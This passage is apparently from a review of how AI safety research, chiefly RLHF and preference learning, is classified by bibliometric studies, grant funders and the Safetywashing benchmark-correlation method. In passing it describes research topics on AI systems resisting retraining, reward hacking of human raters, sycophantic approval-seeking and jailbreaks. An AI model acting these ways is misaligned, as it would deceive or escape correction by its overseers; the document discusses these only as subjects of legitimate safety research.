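The last row represents 2.8 per cent of everything examined for Roytburg and Miller (3.4 per cent with the mixed papers), 4.2 per cent for the forum study and 3.1 per cent for Silva. These totals are similar even though the broad and narrow definitions picked out different research.

### From all papers to safety papers

Roytburg and Miller took 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of the two fields and kept the 11,831 papers whose title or abstract matched at least one. They then gave the titles and abstracts, in batches of eight, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to classify each paper's main topic as safety, ethics or neither. This left 6,442 papers.

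The choice of keywords strongly affects which preference-learning papers are included. The list contains "human feedback", "reward hacking" and "process supervision", so an abstract that spells out "reinforcement learning from human feedback" matches. The printed list, which shows about 80 of the 114 terms, has no entry for "preference optimization" or "DPO", and it includes "alignment" only within longer phrases such as "AI alignment research". The unprinted terms may fill some of these gaps. Two papers on the same loss function could get different results if only one mentions RLHF for comparison.

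Roytburg and Miller also use the same keywords to label papers that pass both filters. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of keywords it matches. A hypothetical abstract that matches only "human feedback" and "gender bias" would score 0.5 and count as mixed. Removing "gender bias" from the abstract would change the label to pure safety, even though the experiments stayed the same.

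Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety terms matched 91 per cent of known safety papers, but they also matched 41 per cent of unrelated NeurIPS papers, and the ethics terms matched 56 per cent of them. At the 56 per cent rate, more than 8,000 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers should have passed the filter, but only 1,970 did. The filter was evidently stricter in the real run than in the test, so it may also have missed more safety papers than the test suggests.

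For the second filter, two people checked 120 of Gemini's decisions. One agreed with Gemini on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. The paper reports the last figure as a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of 0.925. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so this is probably the plain rate of agreement, which isn't comparable to the kappas in other studies.

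Silva had a DeepSeek model read the title and abstract of all 69,290 papers and put each in one of the four classes. Silva avoided keywords because a word like "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two images. The model was instructed to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, since a later stage could remove papers included by mistake but could not recover dropped ones. This screen kept 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers.

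A second DeepSeek model then read the remaining 8,374 papers with a prompt of about 4,100 words. It scored how central the concern was to each paper, with 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to others, and 3 for the main goal. Papers that scored 1 were excluded, which reduced the safety candidates by 990 to 2,182. The second model could flag a paper's class as wrong but could not change it.

Silva's scope rules settle several recurring disputes. For instance, work on social bias in language models usually goes to ethics, and attempts to extract private data from the models go to safety. The prompt has worked examples on privacy, fairness algorithms, making models forget information, attacks and interpretability. *Whose Safety?* does not list preference training among the disputed cases. SafeDPO, which aims to reduce harm, would be easy to classify under the definitions, and so would a method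 for fitting PPO into less memory. The classification of a new loss that its authors say improves "alignment with human preferences" depended on the model's own interpretation of "aligning".

The forum study has the simplest procedure. A single DeepSeek model classified the papers, and each safety paper then got a subdomain and a score out of seven for how central safety was to it. The team revised the prompt until the results looked fair. They published the code, the data and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so readers can look up a paper and dispute its label. But the write-up doesn't report how often the labels agreed with human readers or a second model, so there is no estimate of their error rate.

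### Growth in safety and alignment training

Silva found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The number grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580, probably when research begun after ChatGPT's release first reached conferences. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

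The kind of safety research changed too. Over half of the 2020 papers were about understanding models, but by 2025 about 60 per cent were about attacking, defending, constraining or testing them. Silva connects this change to the spread of chat models.

Most RLHF papers that count as safety probably belong to alignment training, a subdomain of 398 papers, or 18.2 per cent of the safety total. Only interpretability (761) and red-teaming (422) are larger. Silva places alignment training alone in a group labelled "Capability Control & Unlearning", so a table showing only the groups would list research on making chatbots helpful under capability control. Some related work will be under scalable oversight (113 papers), which deals with supervising systems that people struggle to judge.

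About 17 per cent of the alignment-training papers, or roughly 68, mention in the abstract any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 11 per cent of all safety papers. Silva did not count generic phrases such as "harmful content". Among all safety papers, 94 per cent rely on automated metrics and about 1 per cent study people.

The 398 papers are 0.6 per cent of all 69,290, which looks small for a method that every major laboratory uses. The count excludes preference-learning papers that the screen classified as general ML, and any that reached the second stage but were removed because safety was only a minor part of them.

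### When safety is only part of the motive

To check the labels, Silva ran both stages again on samples of papers with a model from another family, Google's Gemma 4. On whether to keep a paper at the first stage, the two models agreed 98 per cent of the time. On whether the concern was more than a side note, they agreed 85 per cent of the time, and kappa fell to 0.46. Kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

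where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each model gave out its labels at random, in its usual proportions. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa for the judgement of motive is low partly because DeepSeek passed 77 per cent of the papers that reached this stage. Two models that each passed 77 per cent at random would agree on about 65 per cent of papers, nearly always by both passing them, so even a high rate of agreement raises kappa only a little. The models also agreed 85 per cent of the time on which group of subdomains a paper belonged to, but kappa was 0.83 for that question because chance agreement is rare when there are many groups. Gwet's AC1, a measure that is more reliable when one label dominates, is 0.79 for the judgement of motive.

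The published numbers also hint at how the models differed. An observed agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.46 imply a chance agreement of about 0.72:

$$\frac{0.85-0.72}{1-0.72}\approx 0.46$$

DeepSeek passed 77 per cent of the papers, so chance agreement would reach 0.72 only if Gemma passed about nine in ten. In that case, most of the disagreements would be over papers where Gemma accepted a claim to be about safety or ethics and DeepSeek dismissed it as a side note.

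In *Whose Safety?*, one of the two authors settled the disagreements and agreed with DeepSeek on 29 of the 34 about motive. This is decent evidence that DeepSeek applied the rule as its author meant it, but weaker evidence that the rule finds real motives, because the reviewer worked from the same titles, abstracts and definitions as the models. The kappa also covers ethics and safety papers together, and safety candidates failed the motive test more often (31 per cent, against 19 per cent for ethics).

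Some of the disagreement must come from ambiguity in the abstracts. One careful reader could take the opening mention of safety in Yang and colleagues' DPO abstract as a goal equal to the others, and another could take it as a side note. *Whose Safety?* names this judgement as its weakest label. Its safety total falls from 3,172 to 2,182 if candidates that mention safety only as a side note are excluded.

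### 1,882 papers, classified twice

Silva also looked up the papers from Roytburg and Miller's study in the new data. Of the 5,446 papers from conferences that both studies covered, Silva matched 4,317 by title. Roytburg and Miller had classified 1,882 of those as safety papers. The table shows how Silva's first stage classified them, with the percentages converted to counts.

| Silva's class | Share | Papers |
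|---|---|---|
| General ML | 32.1% | 604 |
| Reliability | 31.0% | 583 |
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

Barely a quarter of the papers, 514 in all, kept the label. If those papers had then passed the test of motive at the average rate for safety candidates, about 354 would be left.

The 583 reliability papers reflect a difference in how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller followed an older agenda in which making a classifier robust, or making it report its uncertainty, is part of safety. Silva made reliability a separate class so that general improvements in it would not count as safety, a concern taken from the 2024 "Safetywashing" study. Neither choice is a mistake, and a reader who prefers the broader definition can add the safety and reliability classes together.

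Doing so brings the overlap to 1,097 papers, or 58 per cent, and still leaves 604 in general ML. Silva attributes this to the papers using safety terms in a different sense. Silva's example is conservative reinforcement learning, in which an agent avoids actions that its data barely cover. A paper on this subject is likely to mention "distributional shift", which is on the keyword list, and the method does make an agent more cautious. But its usual purpose is to get good performance from a fixed dataset.

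*Whose Safety?* does not say how many of the 604 papers are about preference learning. Some probably are, because Roytburg and Miller list human feedback as a safety keyword and value alignment as part of safety, while Silva classifies work on performance and efficiency as general ML. A paper on more efficient RLHF could easily count as safety research under Roytburg and Miller's definition but not under Silva's.

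The two studies agree far more about ethics. Silva's screen also classed as ethics 81 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers, about 1,696 of 2,091. Agreement that a paper belonged in either ethics or safety was above 95 per cent at the two main ethics conferences but 37 per cent at NeurIPS, where much preference-learning research appears.

Counting in the other direction gives a similar result. Across all of Roytburg and Miller's categories, Silva's screen classified about 680 of the matched papers as safety, which is only 21 per cent of the 3,172 safety candidates in Silva's data. Much of the gap arises because Roytburg and Miller collected their data before the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were available, and 2025 was the biggest year for safety papers. Some papers also failed to match by title. Still, the two totals of around 3 per cent come from largely different sets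 of papers.

### Two counts that agree, perhaps for the wrong reason

Silva and the forum study, by contrast, agree closely:

| Year | Safety's share, Silva | Safety's share, forum study |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 6.4% | 6.1% |

The forum study also reports a 2026 figure of 8.3 per cent for ICLR and ICML. Alignment training makes up 19.6 per cent of its safety papers, compared with Silva's 18.2 per cent. These results would strongly confirm each other if two teams had reached them separately.

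There are good reasons to doubt that they did. Both studies call their safety class "frontier and misalignment" and group truthfulness with reliability and explainable AI. All 17 of the forum study's safety subdomains appear among Silva's 19, even AI welfare, for which the two studies found three papers in total. Silva's other two subdomains cover tests of harm and trustworthiness, and third-party auditing. Both studies also used DeepSeek's Flash models, which may classify papers in similar ways.

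Silva says the subdomains come from published research agendas, naming one from Anthropic and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities. Silva does not cite the forum study. Both teams could have drawn on the same agendas, which would explain the subdomains but perhaps not the matching names of the broader classes. The published record does not show whether one study borrowed from the other or both had a common source.

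The two studies also read mostly the same papers. Silva's figures for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS add up to 3,669 papers in 2020, 4,998 in 2022 and 6,619 in 2023, exactly matching the forum study's totals. These three conferences supply 59 per cent of Silva's papers, so it is safest to treat the two studies as one measurement taken twice. Their agreement shows that the procedure gives stable results with a slightly different prompt and model, but it is only weak evidence about whether "frontier and misalignment" is the right place to draw the line. The comparison with Roytburg and Miller is more informative on that question, because their study uses a different definition, filter and model.

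### How many RLHF papers count as safety

None of the three studies has a category for RLHF. The forum study comes closest to dividing RLHF papers between safety and capabilities. It puts 457 papers under alignment training and spreads the rest across general capabilities and the other classes without counting them, so any estimate of the split has to use information from outside the studies.

PIRA Blog's keyword search allows a rough comparison. It found 503 papers on alignment, RLHF or preference optimization at ICLR 2026 alone, while the forum study put 457 under alignment training at three conferences over eight years. About 43 per cent of the forum study's safety papers are from 2026. If the same share applied to alignment training, about 196 of the 457 papers would be from that year, divided between ICLR and ICML. Even if all 196 had been at ICLR, over 300 of the blog's 503 papers would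 fall outside the forum study's alignment training category.

Some of those will be in other safety subdomains, such as scalable oversight, and the blog's search would have caught papers that use "alignment" only in passing. The two counts may also cover slightly different lists of papers. But the gap is too wide for these problems to explain fully. Most conference papers that use the vocabulary of RLHF probably fall outside the narrow definition of safety research, and the largest group of these is probably in general capabilities.

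The forum study's data are public, so anyone could easily replace this estimate with a real count. They could search all 55,794 titles and abstracts for "RLHF", "preference optimization" and related terms, then count how many of the matching papers fall into each class. The result would still depend on how one model applied one definition, but it would show how often the model classified RLHF papers as something other than safety.

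### Studies that start from human feedback

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, first gathering papers on learning from human feedback and then asking what the papers were for.

They searched the ACL's archive and the language section of a preprint server for titles with at least two words from a list that included "human", "feedback", "align", "prefer", "harm" and "helpful". This produced 175 articles once duplicates were out. Two of the researchers read each abstract and introduction and kept an article if the answer to three questions was yes:

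1. Does it seek to align or adapt AI systems to human preferences and values?
2. Is it mainly about language?
3. Does it contain experiments, data or models?

The two researchers agreed on 82 per cent of the 70 articles they both judged. They kept 57 articles and added 38 from the references, for a total of 95. Of these, 72 involved training a model to produce text that people prefer or value, and 50 of the 72 used large language models.

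None of the questions is about danger, so a paper on more engaging chatbots qualifies as readily as one on refusing unsafe requests. The questions also exclude early RLHF research such as Christiano and colleagues' work on robots and Atari games, which fails the question about language. The search ended in February 2023, three months before *Direct Preference Optimization* appeared. The same search today would still miss that paper, one of the best-known in the field, because its title contains only one of the listed words.

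Kirk and colleagues sorted the 50 language-model papers into two groups by motive. The first group was meant to improve value alignment, for example by making text less toxic, safer or more ethical. The second was meant to improve capabilities, particularly where no automatic measure of success existed. The capabilities group includes Ziegler and colleagues' work on style and summaries and Stiennon and colleagues' summarization paper, although both teams had also written about the safety of future systems.

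Several papers are in both groups. The paper on Google's LaMDA chatbot, for example, appears under both safety and interesting conversation. Kirk and colleagues write that the boundary "is not always clear-cut" and give helpful, honest and harmless behaviour as a common mixed motive. *Constitutional AI* is one of their examples of mixed motives and also appears in the capabilities group. Kirk and colleagues do not say how many papers each group contains, perhaps because the overlap would make the totals hard to interpret.

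The 22 older papers in their review, published between 2014 and 2019, are easier to classify. They used real or simulated human feedback for tasks such as translation, dialogue and online shopping, and none aimed at human values. Language researchers used learning from feedback to improve products before many people described it as alignment.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, assumes that RLHF belongs to alignment research and examines the quality of the evidence. According to Navaie, mainstream AI research shows what a system can do on average, while alignment research must show what a system will not do even in the worst case. This distinction could separate the two kinds of work without requiring guesses about researchers' motives.

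Navaie has registered a plan to sample at least 30 alignment papers from four areas and has reported a pilot with ten, four of them on RLHF. All four pilot papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none of the RLHF papers did. Part of this difference comes from the subject matter, because red-teaming papers are about attacking models. None of the ten papers cited independent verification of its main claim.

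The pilot is very small. None of its four RLHF papers contained worst-case results, and Navaie's method for confidence intervals gives a range of 0 to 49 per cent for the share of all RLHF papers that do. Navaie also coded the papers alone, though the full study is meant to have a second coder from outside.

A separate audit in the same paper scored eight influential works against a proposed code of research practice, from 0 for absent to 2 for fully met. Four were on RLHF: Christiano and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues, InstructGPT and *Constitutional AI*. These averaged 1.0 for matching their claims to their evidence, and 0 for full reporting, for inviting outside attempts to break the result, and for structured accounts of what remained uncertain. The two papers on red-teaming and safety testing averaged 1.5 for inviting such attempts but 0 for transparency, compared with 0.75 for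 the RLHF papers. A second coder scored three of the eight papers, and agreement between the coders was 0.79 (kappa).

Navaie presents the audit as a test of the scoring method rather than a judgment of the field, and chose the papers for breadth instead of at random. Still, the pattern fits what these papers set out to measure. InstructGPT's toxicity results, for example, are average rates over many prompts. The evidence in the founding papers of RLHF looks more like mainstream machine learning than their stated purposes would suggest. But a lot of other safety research would also score poorly on this test, so the result alone cannot show that RLHF belongs in another category.

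### What a title and abstract leave out

A model that reads only titles and abstracts sorts papers by how their authors describe them. Silva acknowledges that the results show what researchers in each field choose to emphasize. Authors no longer pick the category, but they still write the text used to assign it, so adding a sentence about safe deployment may change a paper's category.

Abstracts often leave out the training data, which are the main evidence of purpose in preference learning, and many of the tests, such as the honesty test in the appendix to Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper. A promise of safer AI in the abstract can cause the opposite error if the experiments test only chat quality.

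Giving each paper only one class hides further overlap. Silva mentions a 2025 ACL paper which found that alignment training harmed people from racial minorities. That paper is classed as ethics, so anyone who studied only the 398 alignment-training papers would miss this evidence of side effects.

The data also omit much of RLHF's history. Silva leaves out preprints, workshops, journals and company reports, including the technical reports in which companies describe how they trained their chatbots. The count therefore excludes *Constitutional AI* and Bai and colleagues' study of Anthropic's assistant, which both circulated as preprints.

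Silva's validation cannot catch errors that both models make, because a person reviewed only the papers the models disagreed on. If DeepSeek and Gemma both misread "aligned with human preferences" as a claim about safety, or both misread it as a claim about chat quality, their answers would count as agreement. Silva plans to reclassify a sample using the full texts.

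## How funders draw the line

Funders classify research before it is done. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research, started with a 300-word plan. The funder could then question them about it, which is not possible with a finished abstract. Funders also tend to give reasons for their rules, whereas most conferences only list research areas.

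Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on the call. Applications closed in 2025. Coefficient Giving's newer call, *Project Tailwind*, is for people who want to found AI safety initiatives.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, leads a fund whose backers include charities, other governments, and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, contributes to the UK fund and runs its own programme. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is its research agenda for the programme's latest call, which closed in May.

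| Funder | How the call divides research | Money | Where RLHF comes in | Nearest thing to a rule against capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 21 areas in five clusters | About $40 million; typically $50,000 to $5 million each | By name, mainly as a method that could fail | One area excludes failures that better models would fix |
| UK AISI, 2025 | Two challenges, with priority areas for different disciplines | Over £27 million; £50,000 to £1 million each | Reward models have their own heading | Projects must be more than incremental |
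| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Three aims, divided into research questions | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million, each | Not by name, though the agenda mentions RLVR | No product engineering for immediate use, and no generic capability tests |

None of the three lists capabilities research as such among its exclusions. Neither Open Philanthropy's eligibility rules nor UK AISI's assessment criteria require applicants to estimate how much a project would add to general capability, a side effect that some researchers call a capabilities externality. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy even welcomes work on getting the best possible performance out of a model during capability tests, while acknowledging that strong versions of this work could serve as "post-training capability augmentation".

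For its area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. It excluded hallucinations and honest mistakes because it expected those to disappear as developers made models more capable. This is probably the clearest distinction between alignment and capabilities in any of the calls, and it divides RLHF research. OpenAI counted fewer untruthful answers among RLHF's safety benefits, but a project to reduce ordinary hallucinations would not have qualified for Open Philanthropy's area.

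Open Philanthropy also judged projects by whether companies would do the work anyway. It was interested in small models that do more of their reasoning in readable text, but only if the project took this further than commercial researchers already had reason to.

Schmidt Sciences distinguishes between what a system learns and what it outputs. According to its agenda, existing alignment methods, most of them post-training, often shape behaviour only superficially, so the behaviour fails in unfamiliar or adversarial situations. Schmidt Sciences wants interventions that change the model's effective goals.

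AI companies also fund outside research, on a smaller scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to people doing safety research on models with public weights. One suggested project is to train models so that they improve much more at defending computer systems than at attacking them. This is capabilities research by most definitions, but the company treats it as safety research because the models' defensive skills improve more than their offensive ones.

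### Topics and arguments about risk

Open Philanthropy organized its call for proposals by topic. Its staff had already argued that each area mattered, so applicants mainly had to show that their project met the area's rules. Staff might later ask them to connect the project to one of two goals: controlling AI agents of roughly human ability, or finding safety methods that would still work on far more capable systems. In a few areas, such as new approaches to aligning superintelligence, the written rules required applicants to explain how success would reduce risk.

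UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines scope by risk. A project qualifies if it addresses either of two challenges: preventing AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if they attempt to, or designing systems that do not attempt such things. The listed topics are suggestions, and the institute encourages applicants to propose others.

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI gives applicants 500 words to describe the problem and suggests using some to explain why it matters. Reviewers then judge whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. Applications must meet all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

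Schmidt Sciences falls somewhere between the two. It publishes detailed questions, but accepts proposals that match none of them if they clearly serve a section's scientific objective. A copy of its call on Granted AI, a site that lists grants, gives common reasons for rejection, including not stating what would happen if the project succeeded and what the funder would learn if it failed.

A funding call organized by topic needs detailed rules, because many projects can share a subject with safety research and little else. A call that depends on an argument about risk needs fewer rules, but it favors persuasive writers, much as an abstract that emphasizes safety can sway a classifier. UK AISI partly guards against this by assigning a researcher to help each shortlisted team improve its proposal, then leaving the final assessment to a panel that excludes that researcher.

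### A cheaper version of DPO

Suppose a team proposes a new loss that uses a third less memory than DPO, and plans to test it by comparing win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Most of the papers on DPO variants described earlier are similar.

At UK AISI, the proposal would fit best in the priority area described in *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*. But the institute is interested in such methods as a way to refine behaviour "for specific safety properties", and a chat win rate does not measure a safety property, so the proposal would probably fail on relevance. It could also fail on innovation, since UK AISI wants originality beyond incremental improvements and many DPO variants change one line of the loss.

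The proposal fits none of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas. The closest is alternatives to adversarial training, but projects there have to improve a model's worst behaviour, and a win rate measures average performance. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some research outside its areas, though it gave priority to proposals within them.

None of Schmidt Sciences' nine exclusions clearly applies, because a loss function is not a product about to ship, but the work is harder to match to what the funder wants. Schmidt Sciences asks what evidence would distinguish a real change in a model's goals from "improved in-distribution performance", meaning better results on the kind of material the model was trained on. Higher win rates on ordinary chat requests would be evidence of the latter.

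Thinking Machines Lab gives applicants the most flexibility, because its list of topics is deliberately incomplete. But it wants safety projects, so applicants would have to explain why their project is one.

So all four funders would probably turn the proposal down. They all run safety programmes, and a general machine learning funder might welcome the same plan, so rejection would not make it capabilities research or bad research.

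The team might do better to keep the algorithm and change the experiment. UK AISI expects a company that catches a deployed model misbehaving in minor ways to be reluctant to withdraw it, and thinks the company may try to retrain it while it is still in use. It therefore wants to know how many examples such retraining needs, and suggests studying models deliberately trained to resist retraining. If the new loss corrected these models with half as many examples as DPO, the result would still be about efficiency, but it would also be directly relevant to one of UK AISI's stated problems.

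The same is true of reducing the need for human labels. UK AISI wants methods that train a model to give mutually consistent answers without human labels. It is mainly interested in tasks where people cannot cheaply produce a good label, such as advice on an experiment that nobody has run yet.

### Reward models without good judges

A second team wants to study how reward models fail when people cannot judge the output. It plans to show raters long programs they have no time to check, train a reward model on their choices, and optimize a language model against it.

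This proposal fits easily at UK AISI, which has a heading for reward model training and red-teaming. UK AISI says reward models can fail because raters lack the time, skill or information to label correctly, or because the models generalize badly even from correct labels. It also lists the problem of what a reward model learns when its judges see only part of an output, which is close to the team's plan. Elsewhere, it asks for benchmarks of reward models for tasks that people will be unable to evaluate.

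Open Philanthropy's matching area, "Reward hacking of human oversight", is narrower because the mistakes must come from people. A project qualifies if raters approve programs with hidden bugs and the language model learns to write more of them. The funder says it is not interested in projects that merely show that someone can exploit a learned reward model, for example when the reward model gives high scores to nonsense even though the raters judge well.

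This rule would draw an odd line through past RLHF research. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized too hard, the reward model scored the summaries highly, but people could see that they had become worse. The same experiment would probably not qualify as a new proposal in this area. Bai and colleagues' example of a wrong explanation of US elections comes closer to qualifying, because they thought raters would miss such subtle errors.

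The rule also creates a practical problem. Open Philanthropy wants researchers to compare people's judgements with "gold standard" labels, but nobody can supply those labels for outputs that nobody can judge. Researchers would have to use tasks where they know the right answer and the raters do not, such as programs with hidden tests, and then argue that their results also apply to tasks where nobody knows the right answer.

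Schmidt Sciences devotes a third of its agenda to situations where people cannot reliably check AI systems, or cannot follow how several of them interact. Its questions include when a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system, and whether misleading labels make that training fail. It mainly wants experiments on techniques that help the supervisor, such as having two models debate, so the team would have a stronger case if it tested one. The team could instead present the work as a study of how training replaces an intended goal with a proxy, as in Schmidt Sciences' example of a model that learns to seek users' approval instead of being helpful.

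At Thinking Machines Lab, the study would probably come under "Understanding alignment failure modes", provided the team used a model with public weights.

Both teams work on preference learning and could run much the same training code. The DPO team relies on a judge's verdict to show that its method works. These funders are paying for research into when such verdicts are wrong, which is what the reward-model team studies.

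### A paper with both aims in its title

Researchers do not always choose between the two kinds of work. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, tried to stop preference training from making a model's answers too uniform. They traced the problem to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence combines two quantities, and their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own weight:

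$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\;+\;\alpha H(\pi)\;-\;\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy, $H(\pi)$, is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy, $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is high when the model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and a share $p$ of raters prefers the first. At the optimum, the odds of the model giving the first answer are

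$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer, ordinary RLHF with $\beta=0.1$ gives it about a million times as often as the other. With $\alpha=1$, the model would give it four times as often, matching the population. Slocum and colleagues found that quality suffers when $\alpha$ is that high and that an intermediate value works best. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1, so the minority view would remain very rare.

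The same change can help a model solve problems. In an example from the paper, 60 per cent of preferred solutions to a geometry problem use one technique and 40 per cent use another, and only the second works. By the formula above, a model trained with ordinary RLHF at $\beta=0.1$ would use the second technique in 1.7 per cent of attempts and have a 16 per cent chance of using it at least once in ten attempts. With $\alpha=0.2$, that chance rises to 71 per cent. Slocum and colleagues report higher accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model can make repeated attempts. They also report more varied writing and confidence that better matches accuracy.

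Schmidt Sciences asks how models can represent uncertainty about values, which suits the alignment half of this work, but the mathematics results have no obvious place in its agenda. A case to UK AISI would be harder to make, because its two challenges concern dangerous actions and a chatbot that mostly repeats majority opinions is not attempting one. The work doesn't obviously fit any of Open Philanthropy's areas either.

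The paper's acknowledgements list a Schmidt Sciences fellowship and a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Fellowships support people, and a funder may choose a fellow long before the fellow thinks of a particular paper, so these awards do not show that Schmidt Sciences classified the project as AI safety or that the NSF classified it as general science. Schmidt Sciences also has several AI programmes, including a separate one for interpretability, so its name alone does not show which programme paid. The paper also appeared before the 2026 agenda.

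An acknowledgment of a project grant would be better evidence, though still imperfect. A team can change direction after winning the money, or list every grant that supported any of its members. UK AISI lets each backer of the UK fund score applications by its own criteria, so a grant from the fund does not show which backer's idea of alignment the project satisfied.

The funders' calls don't include a count of RLHF awards by category. UK AISI gives the total value and approximate number of its grants, but not how many funded work on reward models. A useful count would have to start from descriptions of the funded projects and exclude fellowships.

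## Whether safety scores and capability scores move together

Years before these funding calls, safety researchers had suggested sorting research by estimating how much each project adds to general capability, rather than by topic. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wanted researchers to show that their work improves safety more than it improves general capability. By that rule, the classification of a new preference-learning method would depend on its effect on a model, regardless of the area its authors select on a form.

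### Capabilities externalities

Suppose a model scores 50 on a safety test and 50 on a test of general capability. One training method raises only its safety score, to 60. Another raises both scores to 60. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the second method's gain in general capability a capabilities externality, meaning a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. By general capability they mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning about typical problems. They think the second method's effect on overall risk is unclear, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but can do more damage if misused.

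Preference learning is one of their main examples. They cite Bai and colleagues' assistant among projects that train models on people's preferences about general tasks, and argue that such training can amount to making models more intelligent, since "users prefer smarter models". They suggest that researchers could limit this side effect by modelling lasting human values, such as friendship, instead of task preferences.

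Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for authors. One question asks whether the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency, helpfulness and executing clear instructions. The answer would have to be yes for a more efficient version of DPO, and also for InstructGPT. They say that no single answer is decisive, but a yes weakens the case that the work favours safety.

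Their proposal contains a looser standard, which is to improve the ratio of safety to capability, and a stricter one, which is to avoid adding to capability at all. Both can lead to odd choices. If one project adds 1 unit of safety and no capability, and another adds 20 units of safety and 2 of capability, the first ranks higher under both standards, although the second does far more for safety. A sensible choice between them depends on how much harm a unit of capability does, which neither standard specifies.

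### Scoring capability across many models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned the idea into a measurement. Hendrycks and Mazeika were both on the team. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, and they wanted to know which benchmarks make this easy. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They analysed 27 base models, which have had no chat training, separately.
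2. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's total under these weights is its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. This one number captured 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models.
3. They adjusted each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then compared its ranking of the models with the ranking by capabilities score.

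For the comparison they used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ models and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Here is the whole procedure with five invented models and two capability benchmarks:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Chat win rate | Jailbreaks resisted |
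|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 20% | 70% |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 35% | 90% |
| C | 60 | 10 | −1.0 | 30% | 60% |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 60% | 50% |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 50% | 65% |

The first principal component of two positively correlated benchmarks gives them equal weight. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average on both, so its capabilities score is $(1.41+1.41)/\sqrt{2}=2.0$.

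The chat test ranks the models in almost the same order as the capabilities score, with only D and E swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so $\rho = 1-12/120 = 0.9$. For the jailbreak test they add up to 26, so $\rho = 1-156/120 = -0.3$. Ren and colleagues would call the chat test liable to safetywashing, because a company could expect to rank higher on it, but not on the jailbreak test, just by building a more capable model.

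### The 2024 results

The table gives the results for chat models. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.4 as low. For the calibration row, they compared the measures with accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, instead of with the capabilities score.

| Area | High correlation | Low or negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench 0.79, Chatbot Arena 0.62 | |
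| Machine ethics | ETHICS 0.82 | MACHIAVELLI −0.50, sycophancy −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ with clear context 0.77, Winogender 0.76 | Discrim-Eval 0.33, CrowS-Pairs 0.29, BBQ with ambiguous context −0.37 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 0.81 | |
| Supervising advanced systems | QuALITY 0.89, GPQA 0.78 | |
| Calibration | Brier score 0.96 | Root mean square calibration error 0.20 |
| Resistance to attacks | ANLI 0.82, AdvGLUE 0.66, AdvGLUE++ 0.46 | Three kinds of jailbreak, −0.28 to −0.43 |
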